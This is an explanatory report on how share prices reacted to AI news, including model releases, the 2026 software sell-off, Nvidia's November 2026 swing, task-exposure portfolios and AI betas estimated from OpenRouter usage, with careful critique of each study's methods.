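Taboga therefore interprets the release as news of an additional supplier at existing prices. Such news should hurt developers that sell little besides models, but it gives investors no reason to expect lower demand for chips. Zhipu and MiniMax, which are developers of this kind, had by far the largest losses in the table. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but have other large businesses, and their shares barely fell. Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power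 to serve them, which does not suggest lower demand for chips.

The US returns fit this interpretation less well. Alphabet and Meta lost more than Nvidia, although both have the customers and distribution that Taboga thinks protect a company. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling models, yet their pre-IPO futures fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. These futures are weak evidence. Taboga suggests that the two companies are partly protected because they sell complete services that customers find hard to leave.

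Part of Zhipu's fall may have had little to do with its expected profits. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong at a value of about $30 billion. Investors who had bought Zhipu because few Chinese AI developers were publicly traded would soon have had another option. That could have lowered Zhipu's share price even if nobody expected it to lose customers.

Taboga warns against treating any of these returns as effects of the model releases. Both windows were within an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the US and Iran. These events could have added to the effect of a release or hidden part of it, so the falls aren't even reliable upper limits on that effect.

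The returns also aren't adjusted for the market's movement. With the beta of 1.5 assumed earlier for a chipmaker, a 1.5% fall in the market would have lowered Nvidia's shares by about 2.3% in each window. Nvidia's abnormal return was therefore roughly −15% after DeepSeek and −2% after Kimi K3. Its shares typically move by about 4% over two days, so the second figure could easily be chance. Zhipu's fall is unlikely to be chance, because Zhipu would have needed a beta of 23 to fall that far with the market.

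### The software sell-off of early 2026

In early 2026 investors sold software shares because they feared that AI would work too well. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes *The Economist* as reporting that software shares had fallen to a third below their 2025 peak and that IBM dropped by 13% on 23 February. The S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, so the software sell-off was not visible in the index.

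The Center, which regularly polls economists, describes two triggers. One was the progress of agent tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can write and revise programs with little supervision. The other was a widely read scenario from Citrini Research, in which AI agents replace office workers, profits soar, and consumer spending then weakens because so many people have lost good jobs. In the scenario, the S&P 500 gets close to 8,000 by October 2026. The real index set a record above 7,800 that month, but this isn't evidence for the rest of the scenario, because earnings growth is enough to explain the record. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) put the yearly growth in earnings per share for S&P 500 companies at nearly 33%.

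A share price can fall by a third without investors forecasting a collapse in profits. With a required return of 10%, the constant-growth formula gives a price of 20 times next year's cash flow if growth is 5%, and 13.3 times if growth is 2.5%. Investors who halved their long-run growth forecast would therefore have cut the price by a third. So would investors who kept their forecast but saw a one-in-three chance that AI would make the company worthless.

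Investors could have sold for several reasons, each of which would affect share prices differently. If they expected AI to increase competition by making software cheap to write, software companies should have lost value and their customers should have gained. If they expected AI to automate office work in general, companies that sell software per employee would also lose customers, but companies with many office workers would save on wages. If sentiment drove most of the selling, it should have hit whatever companies were in the news, and prices should have recovered once attention moved on.

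In a small test, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) compares eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM and Accenture, with 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may still depend on such systems. Many of these systems use COBOL, a decades-old programming language, and Anthropic had promoted Claude Code as a way to replace it. Cheap modernisation should hurt the service companies and help the financial ones. The table gives average abnormal returns around three events.

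| Event | Days covered | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's webinar on Claude Code, 27 January | 26–28 January | −2.22% | −0.97% |
| Sell-off, 24 February | 23–25 February | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| The same, without the day before | 24–25 February | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| The same, with a longer window | 19–27 February | −7.63% | −4.80% |
| Anthropic's report on AI and jobs, 5 March | 4–6 March | −0.04% | −3.06% |

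The service companies did much worse than the financial ones in February, as expected. But nearly all of their 6.39% loss came on 23 February, the day before the event, and IBM's fall that day accounts for about 1.6 points of it. Gong focuses on the February event partly because it showed the clearest difference between the groups, and choosing a date for that reason tends to exaggerate the result.

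The benchmark is a bigger problem. Gong calculates abnormal returns relative to seven software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, that were exposed to the same scare. If the service companies and the benchmark companies had all fallen by 5% on the same day, the service companies' abnormal return would have been about zero. Trading in the benchmark companies was also about a quarter heavier than usual in February, much like trading in the service companies, which suggests the scare affected both groups. The study can show that investors worried more about IT services than about other software, but it can't measure the whole sell-off.

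Neither competition nor automation easily explains the financial companies' losses. Gong suggests that by March investors were thinking about the cost of reorganising around the new tools. That is possible, but bank shares also respond to interest rates and the state of the economy, and a war broke out in the Middle East around that time.

Gong also found no measurable sign that share prices fell further in February for companies whose official filings had more text about old systems. Service companies' returns were about 2.6 percentage points lower, a difference that chance would produce about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that investors were considering how companies earn their money, and not just selling any company associated with old software.

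Economists were unsure whether such fears made sense. The Kent Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the value of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, objected that large organisations in the Citrini scenario respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible".

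The flat index suggests that investors didn't take the whole scenario seriously either, since a collapse in consumer spending would hurt companies well beyond software. Fear of competition seems to me too narrow to explain the losses at banks, and fear of automation should have raised the value of many large employers. Sentiment probably played some part, because the scenario contained few new facts, though a vivid story can also make investors notice a real risk they had ignored. The difference between the two fears matters for inferring expected AI progress, because software companies can face cheap competition as soon as AI is good at programming, whereas automating most office work would require AI that can do much more.

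### Nvidia's swing in November 2026

Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 47% from their October peak, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026), before their record gain on 23 November 2026, the day Jensen Huang returned as chief executive. The S&P 500 moved sharply on two days that month, by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, and the pattern across firms differed each time. The figures for 5 November come from 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，华尔街全线溃败、无处可藏* (2026), and those for 23 November from The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

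| | 5 November | 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | +4.7% |
| Semiconductor index | −12% | +14% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | +31.5% |
| AMD | −17% | +6.9% |
| Micron | −17% | +19% |
| Amazon and Alphabet | −2% to −4% | +3.5% and +6.3% |

The first fall followed elections in which Democrats won governorships in states with many planned data centres, and voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict building them. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, attributes the selling to fears that the new governors would pause construction. The losses fit that explanation, because a pause would reduce chipmakers' revenue, while cloud companies would at least spend less. The timing is harder to explain, because investors knew the results on 4 November, when shares rose. A strict one-day event study would therefore have indicated that the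 election was good for AI companies.

Nvidia's later losses had more to do with the company itself. Investors had to consider Huang's resignation, the board's investigation into whether he had compromised national security, and a Reuters report on 20 November that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting. They were also questioning how long demand for AI would last. When Huang's resignation became public on 12 November, AMD and Broadcom rose in early trading while Nvidia and several companies that depend on its chips fell (Ruchica S, 2026, *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?*). Investors apparently expected rivals to take some of Nvidia's business.

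AMD rose by 6.9% when Huang returned, about half as much as the semiconductor index, which suggests that relief about the whole industry outweighed the renewed competition from Nvidia. Associated Press reported that Caterpillar, which sells construction equipment, rose by 7.2% and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, by 8.2%. Some of these gains were probably an ordinary rebound after seven days of losses, since futures prices already indicated a rise before the news about Huang. Nvidia beat the semiconductor index by more than 17 percentage points that day, and that part of its gain was most plausibly due to his return.

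## Portfolios sorted by how much of a firm's work AI could do

After a market shock, analysts can usually find some group of firms that fits their explanation. This is harder if they rank firms by a measure fixed before the news, such as how much of their employees' work AI could do. Firms with a lot of such work could save the most on labour, so their shares should rise relative to others if investors expect AI to bring savings.

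### From tasks to firms

The ranking starts with O*NET, a US government database that breaks 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model score each task:

- 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality
- 0.5 if that would require extra software built on ChatGPT or a similar model
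- 0 otherwise

About 14% of the tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Telemarketers came out at 0.96 and stonemasons at 0. A firm's exposure is then the average over its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

firm's exposure = sum of (share of employees in occupation × exposure of occupation)

Suppose an analyst's four tasks score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and a repair technician's score 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Their exposures are the averages of these scores, 0.625 and 0.125. A firm with 80% analysts and 20% technicians has an exposure of 0.525, and a firm with the opposite mix has 0.225.

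*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) weights occupations by payroll instead, which is better for estimating savings. If analysts earn twice as much as technicians, the second firm's exposure rises from 0.225 to 0.29. The paper also finds a correlation of 0.848 between two widely used sets of occupation scores, so researchers mostly agree about which jobs are exposed.

The data on who works where are weaker. Eisfeldt and colleagues used employee counts that the data firm Revelio Labs compiles from LinkedIn and other online profiles. Textile mills had an average exposure of 0.42, the same as data-processing companies, perhaps because factory workers seldom have LinkedIn profiles.

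A firm's products can also be exposed to AI, which may help or hurt the firm. A translation agency could save money on translators but lose customers who use AI instead. Nvidia's workforce is highly exposed (0.47), but the company has far more to gain from selling chips than from saving on engineers. A rise in the share prices of firms with exposed workforces is therefore evidence of expected labour savings only if product exposure doesn't explain it.

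### The "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio

Eisfeldt and colleagues calculated the exposure of 2,518 listed US firms from their March 2022 workforces, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They sorted the firms into five groups and formed a portfolio, called Artificial Minus Human, by buying the most exposed group and selling the least exposed group short. Within each group, larger firms get more weight. The average exposure is 44.5% in the most exposed group and 26.1% in the least exposed group.

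Between 30 November 2022, the day of the release, and 14 December, the portfolio earned an average of 0.45% a day, or almost 5% in total. The table shows how the return changes with different methods and dates.

| Test | Average daily return |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.45% |
| Adjusted for the market's movement | 0.44% |
| Adjusted for the market and four other common factors, such as firm size | 0.35% |
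| The same, without information and professional services firms | 0.38% |
| 29 November to 7 December | 0.25% |
| 29 November to 21 December | 0.26% |
| Ten trading days before and ten after the main window | −0.09% |

The pattern also appears within industries. When Eisfeldt and colleagues split each industry into thirds by exposure, the top third returned 0.31% a day more than the bottom third, after adjusting for the market. Splitting the whole market into thirds gave almost the same figure, 0.30%.

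The first version of the paper, from May 2023, found an exception in real estate and leasing, where highly exposed firms did worse than less exposed ones, possibly because investors thought new competitors would use AI to displace them. Across the whole market, the gain lasted. The portfolio rose again in early March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, and by the end of that month it was up by more than 9%.

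Firms with useful data gained the most. A GPT model rated each firm's annual report from 0 to 3 for evidence that the firm held data worth analysing with AI. Among firms rated 2, an extra 10 percentage points of exposure went with an abnormal return about 4 points higher, while higher exposure brought no measurable gain among firms rated 0. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that such data are hard for new competitors to copy, so the firms that own them can keep more of the savings.

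### Other explanations for the 5%

Other economic news also came out in those two weeks. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose by about 3%. On 13 December the US government reported lower inflation than economists had expected. Such news tends to help firms with few physical assets and profits expected far in the future, and highly exposed firms have fewer physical assets than others. The five-factor adjustment should remove some of this effect, and it lowers the daily return by about a fifth.

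The timing doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused the gain. The portfolio's return from 29 November to 7 December adds up to only 1.7%, so roughly 3 of the 5 percentage points came later. Investors may have needed time to work out what ChatGPT meant for each firm, since it was still getting about 50,000 mentions a day on Twitter two weeks after its release. But the later gain also coincides with the inflation report.

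A few very large companies also strongly influence the result. Microsoft accounted for nearly half the combined value of the 15 most exposed large firms, and its shares rose by about 7% during the event window. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, so it could gain for reasons unrelated to its own labour costs. Tesla was among the least exposed large firms, and its shares fell by about 13% amid worries about demand for its cars and about Elon Musk's attention to Twitter. If Microsoft made up 35% of the Artificial group and Tesla 8% of the Human group, which are rough estimates based on the firms' values, the two contributed about 3.5 of the 5 points.

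The portfolio still does well in a test that leaves out information firms, including Microsoft. But the test keeps the chipmakers, because they count as manufacturers. Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and AMD make up about two thirds of the value of the highly exposed large firms that remain.

Eisfeldt and colleagues accounted for product exposure more directly, using four measures that included mentions of AI in annual reports and a Goldman Sachs list of firms likely to benefit soon. Among firms in the same industry, those with 10 points more workforce exposure had returns 2.9 points higher on average. Controlling for all four measures reduced this difference to 1.75 points, perhaps partly because fewer firms had complete data. It is still statistically significant, so workforce exposure probably did matter to investors. But these regressions also give large firms more weight, and the 1.75-point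 difference accounts for only a small part of the movement in share prices that fortnight.

### Did investors expect AI to replace workers?

A high exposure score shows that AI could be useful in a job, but not whether it would replace the worker or make the worker more valuable. Either outcome could raise profits. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out the same limitation in another common exposure index.

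To distinguish workers AI could replace from those it could help, Eisfeldt and colleagues used O*NET's distinction between core tasks, which are central to an occupation, and supplemental ones. Correcting errors is a core task for proofreaders, so AI that does it well could replace them. Preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for architects, so AI that does it leaves them more time to win commissions and design buildings.

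The researchers then compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using job postings up to August 2023 and wages up to October 2023. The table shows the changes associated with 21 percentage points more exposure, which is one standard deviation.

| Source of the exposure | Job postings | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −8% | −0.5% (could be chance) |
| Core tasks only | −14% | −1.4% |
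| Supplemental tasks only | +8% | +1.8% |

Firms with high exposure also cut their postings for the most exposed jobs, by about 11% for each standard deviation of firm exposure, but their employment in those jobs fell by only 0.6%. Over the six months after the release, analysts raised their forecasts of these firms' 2023 earnings per share by 2.6% more than for other firms, while revenue forecasts did not change significantly. Actual gross profits also rose slightly in data up to September 2024. Eisfeldt and colleagues infer from this that investors expected firms to save money by replacing labour.

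That reading is reasonable, but each step has problems, starting with the definition of exposure. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, points out that tasks which take half as long with ChatGPT may be the ones where it replaces labour, so the method could be biased towards finding substitution.

Dessaint also noticed that, according to the paper's estimates, exposure through supplemental tasks alone would greatly lower a firm's value. This is puzzling, because making workers more productive should help the firm. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, since supplemental tasks provide less than 30% of the exposure at nine firms in ten. But the estimates also imply that the gain from exposure falls to zero once supplemental tasks provide about 20% of it, and the median firm is at 19%. So at nearly half the firms, more exposure should have brought no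 gain or even a loss.

The fall in job postings has other possible causes. Hiring was very strong in early 2022, when the data begin, and many technology firms were shrinking a year later. Eisfeldt and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month, and postings still fell more for exposed jobs. That comparison can't rule out that firms in general had hired too many programmers and office staff during the boom and would have cut back anyway. August 2023 also seems early for AI to have replaced many workers, since few firms had built it into their operations by then.

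The revenue result is only weak evidence against higher demand. The estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with revenue forecasts rising by up to 19% for each standard deviation of exposure, so the test might have failed to detect that investors expected exposed firms to sell much more.

Whelan (2025), in a discussion also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asks whether the gain came from higher expected profits or a lower required return. The higher earnings forecasts support the profit explanation, though analysts may have made some of these revisions for reasons unrelated to AI.

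### What a 5% gain can mean

If higher expected profits explain the whole gain, the present value of profits at highly exposed firms rose by 5% relative to profits at less exposed ones. An analyst can convert this into a yearly saving only by assuming when the saving starts, how long it lasts and how likely it is.

A firm that pays 200 a year in wages and earns a profit of 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 10%. A 5% gain adds 50 to that value. Ignoring tax, any of the following expectations would justify the gain.

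| What investors expect | Saving per year | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent saving from next year | 5 | 2.5% |
| A saving that lasts five years, until competitors catch up | 13.2 | 6.6% |
| A permanent saving that starts in six years | 8.1 | 4.0% |
| A 10% chance of a permanent saving from next year | 50 | 25% |

The return is the same in the first row, which could come from slightly faster paperwork, and the last, which describes a radical change in how the firm works. The return also can't be converted into a number of jobs, because a firm can save 5 by employing fewer people, paying them less, or avoiding new hires as it grows.

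The exposure scores do help to compare the gain with what AI could in theory have saved. The Artificial group's exposure was about 18 percentage points higher than the Human group's. With wages of 200 a year, that is 36 of additional exposed work, and halving the time it takes would save 18 a year. Investors who expected a permanent saving of 5 a year would therefore have been assuming that shareholders would keep a little over a quarter of the potential benefit. The rest could go to customers, workers or the companies that sell AI, or firms might never realise it.

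Gregor Schubert, who co-wrote the paper, applied similar arithmetic to the whole economy in a talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026). He estimated the potential value of 2023's AI models at around $1 trillion of labour a year, but called the calculation very rough.

Analysts' earnings forecasts imply a larger gain from AI exposure than share prices do. Eisfeldt and colleagues put the revised forecasts into a valuation model and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure should have raised a firm's value by 6.7%. The corresponding rise in share prices was only 1.7%. Investors may have expected competition to erode the savings from AI. Or the forecasts may reflect later news such as GPT-4, since analysts revised them over six months and the share prices cover two weeks.

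### Did the pattern last?

Exposure has predicted well which firms adopt AI. Schubert reported that by the end of 2024, highly exposed firms were much more likely to ask for generative AI skills in their job postings. The effects on employment are less clear. According to Schubert, researchers had mostly found small effects by May 2026, though gains in some jobs may be offsetting losses in others.

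For share prices, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that its event study of later model releases gave similar results to the 2022 portfolio. But it measures a firm's exposure by how its shares move with AI use, and this measure is almost unrelated to task scores. When the researchers used share returns to calculate each occupation's exposure, existing task-based measures explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations. Occupations with a lot of non-routine analytical work were less exposed than others on this measure, although Eisfeldt and colleagues had found such work to be among the most exposed. This suggests that investors from 2024 to 2026 were not mainly rewarding firms for having work that AI could do.

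The software sell-off of early 2026 fits the same pattern. IBM, whose shares fell sharply, had the highest workforce exposure of any large firm in the 2022 ranking. ServiceNow and Adobe, which sell software, were also in the top 15. Sudheer Chava, who moderated Schubert's talk, noted that some data-rich companies that investors had expected to benefit were losing value because Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing tools that competed with them. A company whose employees mostly write software usually sells software too, so the same improvement in AI can lower its costs and threaten its sales.

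Following the original portfolio to the present would not show whether investors still expect labour savings. Nvidia was worth $360 billion when Eisfeldt and colleagues ranked the firms, and Hong put its value at about $4 trillion during trading on 23 November 2026. In a portfolio weighted by market value, changes in Nvidia's share price could easily outweigh the effect of investors' beliefs about office work at hundreds of smaller firms.

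## Firms whose shares move with AI use

Task scores show which firms AI should affect, as judged by researchers or a language model. An analyst can also look at which shares have risen in weeks when people used more AI. A share's AI beta measures how strongly its price moves with AI use, after allowing for the overall market. Estimating it requires no information about what the firm sells or whom it employs.

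### Estimating an AI beta

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by the economists Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski, uses records from OpenRouter, whose users consumed 380 trillion tokens across more than 400 models between January 2024 and April 2026. For each week, the three economists calculated the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users. They rescaled each series to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and combined them into a single "AI factor":

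AI factor = 0.665 × token growth + 0.559 × spending growth + 0.496 × user growth

These weights capture as much as possible of the three series' joint movement. The economists then ran a regression for every US share, using the latest 13 weeks, and repeated it each week:

share's return = α + β_AI × AI factor + β_M × market return + error

Both returns are in excess of the safe interest rate, and β_AI is the AI beta. Suppose a share has a market beta of 1.2 and tends to gain an extra 2% when the AI factor is one standard deviation above its average. If the market rises by 1% in such a week, the regression predicts a gain of 3.2%, plus α.

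Because the AI beta is estimated alongside a market beta, it can be zero even for a firm that depends heavily on AI. This happens if growing AI use lifts the whole market and the firm's shares rise only as much as their market beta predicts. This may be why the ranking looks odd. AppLovin, which helps app developers sell advertising, had the highest average AI beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. AMD, which sells AI chips, was among the 15 lowest, and the average for high-technology firms was close to zero.

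The regression in Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens* (2026) can't show that investors expect highly exposed companies to benefit from the productivity AI brings, although the paper interprets high exposure that way. Western Digital, which makes data storage, also ranked near the top, and it could gain from a data-centre boom even if AI made nobody more productive.

### The return on high-beta shares

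Each week for 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, the economists sorted about 3,400 shares into five groups by AI beta and recorded each group's return over the following week, giving larger firms more weight. The average weekly return above the safe rate rose from −0.16% in the least exposed group to 0.15%, 0.20%, 0.28% and finally 0.44% in the most exposed. The economists call the gap between the top and bottom groups, 60.4 basis points a week, the AI premium.

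| Test | Weekly gap in basis points |
|---|---|
| Main result | 60.4 |
| Adjusted for five common factors and momentum | 52.6 |
| Firms compared with others in their industry | 54.1 |
| AI beta estimated after allowing for high-technology shares | 48.7 |
| The same, for chip shares | 35.0 |
| The same, for funds that hold AI and robotics shares | 53.1 |
| All firms weighted equally | 29.3 |
| Weeks with a frontier model release left out | 34.3 |

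Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming. It needs checking here because the high-beta firms' shares had risen more over the previous year than those of the low-beta firms.

The technology rally does not fully explain the gap, but the gap is weaker in some versions of the analysis than the main result suggests. It drops to 26 basis points when chip shares are allowed for and the usual factors are removed, and to 19 when companies are weighted equally. Either result could easily be chance. Much of the evidence therefore comes from large companies, and some of it may come from the boom in chips.

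The gap also seems to depend on the type of AI use. It was 51.6 basis points when the economists estimated betas from the use of closed models alone, and 23.0 when they used open models. It was also larger for established paying users (44.5) than for new ones (18.5). They conclude that investors care most about frontier models and serious users. That is plausible, but the difference between closed and open models is only about 29 basis points, with a typical error of about 27 if the two gaps were unrelated. Outside the US the gap was far smaller, at 10 basis points a week in developed markets and a statistically insignificant 5 in emerging ones.

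### Returns around model releases

The economists' event study measured how much high-beta shares gained when new models came out. Around releases by five frontier developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI), the most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later. At the average pace of other weeks, their lead would have been about 0.4%. Adjusting for common factors reduces the 1.7% to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. The reaction to other developers' releases was smaller.

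Leaving out the weeks with frontier releases lowers the average gap from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points. If a quarter of the 108 weeks had such a release, the gap in those weeks must have averaged about 140 basis points and accounted for more than half of the total return.

### Pay for risk, good news or luck

A high past return is easily mistaken for a high expected one. Over any period,

realised return = return investors required + effect of unexpected news

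Investors may have required higher returns from high-beta shares because they considered them risky. Or AI may have kept advancing faster than investors expected, which would have raised the prices of the firms that stood to gain. Or those firms may have had good luck unrelated to AI. Investors could have expected only the extra required return.

If AI kept surprising investors, their earlier forecasts were too low, but prices have since caught up and there is no reason for the gap to continue. If investors instead required a higher return for taking risk, the gap doesn't show whether they were pessimistic or optimistic about AI, but it would suggest that they expect AI progress to make them richer. This is because people demand a higher return on shares that do well when they are already prosperous. *Hedging the Singularity* assumes the opposite about AI progress, so in its model investors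 accept a lower return on AI shares.

The gap in returns is so large that it is unlikely to be compensation for risk alone. At 60.4 basis points a week, it compounds to 37% a year, which would multiply an investor's money by 23 in ten years. Its reported statistical significance implies that it typically varied by about 2.2% a week. In annual terms, the average return is about 31% before compounding, with a volatility of 16%. An equally volatile market that earned 4 percentage points a year more than bonds would offer about an eighth of that reward. Investors who knew of such an opportunity would have bought the high-beta shares, raising their prices and lowering their future returns.

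A reverse DCF leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that low-beta and high-beta shares both cost 20 times next year's cash flow, and that investors require a 10% annual return on the low-beta shares. The constant-growth formula then implies that investors expect the low-beta firms' cash flow to grow by 5% a year forever. If investors really required 31 percentage points more on the high-beta shares, they would have to expect those firms' cash flow to grow by 36% a year forever.

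Investors might well require a smaller premium, but two years of data are too little to detect it. A premium of 4 percentage points a year is about 8 basis points a week. With weekly swings of 2.2%, it would take about 60 years of data to distinguish that from zero at the usual significance level. Even the observed gap is estimated imprecisely, with the paper's 95% confidence interval running from 24 to 97 basis points a week, or 13% to 65% a year.

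The economists think both risk and revised expectations may have contributed to the gap. They point out that it persists outside release weeks, so reactions to new models can't fully explain it. But good news about AI also comes from earnings reports, chip orders and funding rounds, so the remaining 34.3 basis points could still consist largely of surprises. That remainder is also about 19% a year, which is too large to be a plausible reward for risk.

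### Noisy betas from a small platform

Thirteen weeks of data give only a rough estimate of how a share responds to AI use. If a share typically moves by 6% a week, the error in its estimated response to the AI factor (its AI beta) is about 6% ÷ √13, or 1.7 percentage points. Even if no share responded to AI use, sorting shares by their estimated betas would produce a top group with an average of about 2.3 points. The actual average for the top group was 2.9, so much of the apparent variation in AI betas may be noise. The most volatile shares are also concentrated in the top and bottom groups, as they would be if the ranking were largely due to errors.

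This kind of noise doesn't explain the gap in returns. Random errors put firms in the wrong groups, which should make a true gap look smaller. When the economists pulled each beta towards the average, in proportion to how unreliable it was, a gap of 46.2 basis points remained. The noise matters more for anyone using a single firm's AI beta to measure what investors expect from that firm.

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens. A sample that small could still track overall use if it were representative, but OpenRouter's users are more likely than most to be developers. Its weekly growth also depends on how many customers join or leave the platform, so the 1,400-fold rise in weekly use over the sample period, from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion, must partly reflect OpenRouter's own popularity.

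*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Using later OpenRouter data, it found almost no correlation (0.04) between weekly growth in AI agents' token use on open models and on closed ones. If both followed a worldwide trend in agent use, the correlation should have been much higher.

### Which occupations have high exposure

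The economists also converted firms' AI betas into scores for occupations. They averaged the betas of the firms in each industry, then averaged these industry betas for each occupation, weighted by the share of its workers in each industry. For example, if retail had an average AI beta of 1 and health care −1, an occupation with 80% of its workers in retail and 20% in health care would score 0.6.

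Occupations with one standard deviation more interactive work, such as persuading or teaching, scored 0.16 standard deviations higher, and those with more non-routine analytical work scored 0.17 lower. These effects are small. The various measures of tasks and skills explain only 2% to 11% of the differences between occupations, though the task-based exposure scores explain less.

An occupation's score reflects how shares in the industries that employ it move with AI use, so the scores don't support Tsyvinski's forecast, quoted by Yale University, that "interactive job skills will be rewarded while analytical skills get penalized". Nurses score low because health-care shares have tended to lag when AI use grows quickly, which may have nothing to do with nursing. An accountant in a shop and one in a hospital do similar work, but their employers' shares move the score for accountants in opposite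 directions. A high score can also accompany job losses. If investors expect retailers to replace sales staff with AI, retail shares should rise with AI use, and so should the score for sales staff. The paper distinguishes its scores from forecasts of displacement.

A different beta does seem to predict hiring. Borri and colleagues replaced the AI factor with growth in the tokens of responses that end by calling an outside tool, for example to run code, and estimated each firm's "agentic beta" over 26 weeks. They compared it with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed US firms. A firm whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. After they controlled for the agentic beta, the broad AI beta had no statistically significant relation to postings.

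They also looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Before the release, firms with higher agentic betas had not been posting fewer jobs. In the six months after it, their postings grew 4.7% less for each standard deviation of agentic beta. The slowdown was mainly in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

The job-posting comparison is better evidence about jobs than the occupation scores, because it measures what firms did after investors had priced their shares. But not every posting leads to a hire, and the comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have hired at similar rates. The agentic beta is a poor predictor of returns. In the earlier paper, sorting shares by their sensitivity to agentic use produced a return gap of only 2.4 basis points a week, which was not statistically significant. Apparently, investors can tell which firms agents will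 affect, but those firms do not earn unusual returns, as one would expect if prices already reflected the effect.

### Inferring how much AI helps software engineers

Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab (2026) also use the co-movement of shares, in *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, to estimate a productivity gain in software engineering. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, their method uses the sensitivity of firms' share returns to an index of AI shares, so it relies on AI companies' share prices rather than on token use.

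Analysts can infer a productivity gain from share returns. In a hypothetical example, a firm earns a profit of 100 a year and pays its software engineers 50. If AI makes the engineers 20% more productive, the firm can get the same work done for 50 ÷ 1.2, or about 41.7, which adds 8.3 to its yearly profit. If the saving is permanent and the firm keeps all of it, its shares should gain 8.3% relative to those of a similar firm with no engineers. An analyst who observed that difference as AI shares boomed could use it to calculate the 20% productivity gain.

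Multiplying the productivity gain by the engineers' share of national income gives the effect on the whole economy. If their pay is 1% of GDP, a 20% gain adds about 0.2% to output. Many firms could therefore become noticeably more valuable while the economy barely grew faster, unless better software also sped up progress elsewhere.

Inferring AI's productivity gains from software companies' share prices requires separating its effect on costs from its effect on sales, which is hard because AI affects both. If lower costs raise a company's value by 8% and expected competition reduces it by 8%, the share price doesn't move, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that AI has not helped the company's engineers. A fall in the return investors require could also raise both AI and software shares without any change in expected productivity.

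Direct measurements are a useful check, but they depend on which output researchers count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. After developers had adopted a succession of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, their coding activity was 180% higher, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Investors presumably care mostly about software that customers can buy, so a modest estimate from share prices would be consistent with a very large increase in the amount of code.

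### Does news about AI risks affect returns?

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examined how shares move with news about the harm AI might do, rather than with AI use. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, used a statistical model to sort them into topics, and matched the topics to seven types of risk. Four types had enough news to form a daily series: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how each share responded to unexpected changes in each series.

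Only the misinformation series was reliably related to later returns. After adjustment for common factors, shares that tended to rise when coverage of misinformation unexpectedly increased earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares that tended to fall. That is about 6% to 7% a year, a much more believable risk premium than 37%. The result also held in all 30 versions of a second test, which varied the period used to estimate the betas and the other factors included.

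It probably has little to do with misinformation, however. Coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the series as a sign that AI policy is becoming clearer. On this reading, high-beta shares do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors require a higher return to hold them.

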